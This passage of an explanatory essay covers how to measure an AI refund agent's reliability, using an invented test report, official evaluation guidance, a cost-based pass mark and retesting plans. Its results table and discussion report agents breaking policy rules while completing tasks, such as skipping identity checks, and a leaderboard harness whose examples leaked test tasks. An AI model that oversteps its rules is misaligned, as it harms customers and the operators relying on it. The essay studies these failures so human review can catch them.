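Their reply holds for newer models too, since even the best one on Thinkingbox failed about a third of its runs. The doubt about future agents is a forecast based on older models, so it is much less certain.

The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone using an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weights or leave a measure out. That is sensible, but it weakens the case for publishing a single score. The top three agents on the results site score 0.87, 0.86 and 0.85. For a user who cares only about consistent outcomes, not the order of steps or the cost, all three score between 0.87 and 0.88.

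An agent's performance also depends on the task. Princeton University's *Agent* reports a consistency of 0.61 for GPT-5.5 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, so an average of the two would overstate its consistency on GAIA and understate it on τ-bench.

The dispute stems from a disagreement about what testers can define. The classical engineering definition of reliability requires a clear notion of failure, a known mix of requests and stated operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of these exists yet for agents in general, so they offer working measures for comparison in the meantime. That may be right for a general assistant, but the refund desk has a written specification, a log of requests and a list of conditions, so it can report its agent's reliability directly.

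### A one-page report for the refund agent

Suppose the shop has carried out its plan of 300 tasks with five runs each, plus the tests under altered conditions. Its report might look like this, with invented results:

| Item | Result | 95% interval for new requests |
|---|---|---|
| System | Agent version 1.4; appendix lists model, provider, settings and harness code | |
| Test | 300 tasks × 5 runs in one week; simulated customers; no tool faults added | |
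| Success rate, test mixture | 1,230 / 1,500 = 82.0% | 79% to 85% |
| Success rate, weighted by real requests | 86.8% | 84% to 90% |
| Tasks passed in all, some and no runs | 195, 86 and 19 | |
| pass^4 | 67.6% | 63% to 73% |
| Requests in fragments | −8 points on retest (−11 at first) | −12 to −4 |
| Price missing from the order | −6 points | −10 to −2 |
| Correction midway | −5 points | −9 to −1 |
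| Refund tool times out once | −4 points | −8 to 0 |
| Irrelevant detail | −1 point | −5 to 3 |
| Reformatted dates | No change | −4 to 4 |
| Different simulated customer | +1 point | −3 to 5 |
| Right outcome when the policy rules out the request | 180 / 300 = 60% | 50% to 70% |
| Completion within constraints, test mixture | 1,095 / 1,500 = 73.0% | 69% to 77% |
| Completion within constraints, weighted | 78.2% | 74% to 82% |
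| Runs with a violation, by worst severity | Low 138, medium 42, high 0 | High: below 1% |
| Cost | $0.40 a run; $0.55 per completion within constraints | |
| Excluded runs | 14, on nine tasks, after a database failure; all repeated | |
| Grader | Supervisor agreed with 96 of 100 sampled verdicts | |

The weighted rates use the frequencies in the shop's specification. Fragments caused the largest drop, so the shop retested them on different tasks. The smaller figure from the retest is more credible than the original.

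Someone in a hurry could write three headlines from this page that the data don't support:

- "The agent handles 87% of refunds correctly." That rate includes refunds in which the agent broke a rule. The shop can say that, with simulated customers and its usual mixture of requests, the agent completed 78% of requests within the rules.
- "The agent commits no serious violations." It committed none on 300 tasks, which is compatible with a rate of up to 1%. With 200 requests a day, that would be two a day.
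- "Payment timeouts make no difference." The interval for timeouts includes zero, but it also includes a drop of eight points. Timeouts may still matter little overall, because they affect only 2% of calls in normal use.

The row for excluded runs can change how readers judge everything else. Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline Leaderboard* explains that it dropped one harness's results because the file of worked examples the harness gave the agent contained tasks from the test. Readers who had seen the old scores needed that explanation. The leaderboard also states that its costs don't include the savings from caching, which buyers would want to know when comparing those costs with a real bill.

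The shop should also record how many versions of the agent's instructions it tried before the final test. In its guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who adjust prompts over successive runs to document each change, the reason for it and its effect. If the shop chose the best of 20 versions by their scores on the same 300 tasks, the 82% would partly reflect luck, and the interval wouldn't account for that error.

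### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers only some of these rows. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft known as AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for testing language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft and asks for several additions:

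| Subject | In the draft | What Princeton asked NIST to add |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | Mainly capability; many practices also apply to robustness | Reliability as a separate objective |
| Repeated runs | Number of trials per item, as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty | Repeats as a basic requirement, with each task's variation reported |
| Altered conditions | Analyses of sensitivity to prompts | Planned tests of rewording, data formats and tool faults |
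| Confidence | Nothing | Comparison of the agent's stated confidence with its results |
| Constraints | Worst-case behaviour and publication of transcripts, as emerging practices | Explicit rules in each benchmark, with the frequency and severity of violations |

The draft also advises evaluators to consider publishing results for individual items. If those results included every run, readers could calculate pass^k and make paired comparisons. Princeton adds that evaluators should qualify a claim according to how the agent will be used, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose work someone checks but too low for an agent that acts alone.

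Even Princeton's additions and its results site leave out the share of runs that an agent completes without breaking a rule. GPT-5.5 completed 79.5% of the airline runs and broke no rule in 93.6%, so the share it completed without a violation could be anywhere from 73.1% to 79.5%. Princeton has the trajectories, so it could publish the exact figure.

NIST demonstrates Keller and colleagues' statistical methods for uncertainty using 22 models and three sets of benchmark questions. A tester would have to adapt these methods for agents, whose runs can also vary because of tools and simulated users.

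The International Network's guidance does not cover tests of agents, the interpretation of results, or tests of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. For agents, it refers readers to other work, including the NIST draft and the Princeton study. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's members discussed open questions about evaluating agents when they met in Seoul in July.

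According to the network's guidance, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results carry over from the test to real conditions, which is what the shop wants to know. Reproducibility means that repeating the evaluation gives similar results, which doesn't show that the agent itself is consistent. For example, if two laboratories both find that an agent succeeds half the time on every task, their result is reproducible even though the agent is unreliable.

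Rabanser and colleagues want a reliability profile to be a standard part of every model release. Until that happens, a buyer can compare a developer's system card, which describes a new model and its tests, with the rows of the shop's report. A single-run benchmark score fills in one row at most. A refusal rate on harmful requests doesn't fill in the row for violations, because an agent can refuse to write malware and still skip an identity check.

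### Setting a pass mark

The Princeton study recommends minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real use, but it doesn't give a method for choosing them. The shop can work out a pass mark from what failures cost and how likely someone is to catch them. The agent is worth using if its expected cost per request is no higher than a colleague's, so the lowest acceptable rate of completion within constraints is

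pass mark = 1 − (h − a − r) / (d × c + (1 − d) × L)

where h is what a colleague costs per request, a the cost of a run, r the cost of reviewing it, d the chance of catching a failure in time, c the cost of a caught failure and L the average cost of one that gets through. The top of the fraction is what the shop saves on each request before any failures. The bottom is the average cost of a failure.

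A colleague handles a request in five minutes, so h is $2.50. A run costs $0.40. If someone catches a failure in time, the colleague redoes the work for $2.50. Suppose an uncaught failure costs $20 on average in wrong payments, complaints and lost customers. Without review, automatic checks catch half of the failures. A supervisor who spends a minute checking each refund before the money is sent adds $0.50 per request and might catch more.

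| | No review | Review catches 90% | Review catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving per request before failures | $2.10 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| Average cost of a failure | $11.25 | $4.25 | $9.50 |
| Pass mark | 81% | 62% | 83% |

The agent completes 78.2% of requests within the rules, with an interval from 74% to 82%. It passes easily if the supervisor catches 90% of failures. Without review, it would need 81% to pass, which is above its measured rate, so the shop shouldn't let it work alone.

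The third column matters because review can become a formality. If the supervisor approves nearly everything and catches only 60% of failures, the review costs more than it saves and the agent fails again. The shop can measure d by planting known errors among the refunds awaiting approval.

The calculation assumes that colleagues never make mistakes. If their mistakes cost the shop an average of $0.50 per request, the pass mark without review falls to 77%. The agent's measured rate is then just above the pass mark, but the lower end of its interval isn't, so the shop would need to test the agent on more tasks or run a cautious trial with real customers.

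Grave violations need a separate limit because the $20 average excludes them. If each one costs $5,000, a single grave violation in about 2,400 requests would cancel the saving of $2.10 per request. Showing that the rate is lower would take about 7,100 different tasks without a grave violation. The shop can't afford such a test, so the refund tool should block these actions wherever it can.

### When to test again

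A report describes one version of the agent at one time, so the shop should test again when it changes the model, provider, instructions, tools or refund policy, or when the mix of requests in its log changes. It should also retest on a schedule, because a provider may change how it serves a model without telling customers.

OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many model providers, does this continuously with τ²-bench, a successor to the benchmark by Yao and colleagues. It runs the airline tasks through the same connections that serve its customers, so each score reflects both the model and the provider. It uses the results to decide where to send requests that involve tools. It chose an easy benchmark so that differences in scores would come from problems with a provider and not the limits of a model.

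The shop can run 100 of the old tasks five times each for $200 instead of repeating the whole $6,000 test each time. A paired comparison with the earlier results then has about an 80% chance of detecting a six-point drop. If the shop did this weekly at the usual 5% significance level, it would falsely detect a drop about once every nine months, so it should repeat the test before withdrawing the agent.

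Old tasks become less useful as developers adjust the agent to pass them. Each quarter, the shop could replace some of them with tasks based on recent requests, and keep others hidden from its developers. Failures with real customers make good new tasks, but the shop should report the results on those tasks separately, because a test built only from past failures will make the agent look worse than it is.

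The pass mark needs updating too. If the shop starts selling more expensive goods and an uncaught failure costs $40 instead of $20, the pass mark rises from 81% to 90% without review and from 62% to 74% with good review. The agent's 78.2% would then be only about four points above the pass mark, even with a supervisor checking every refund.
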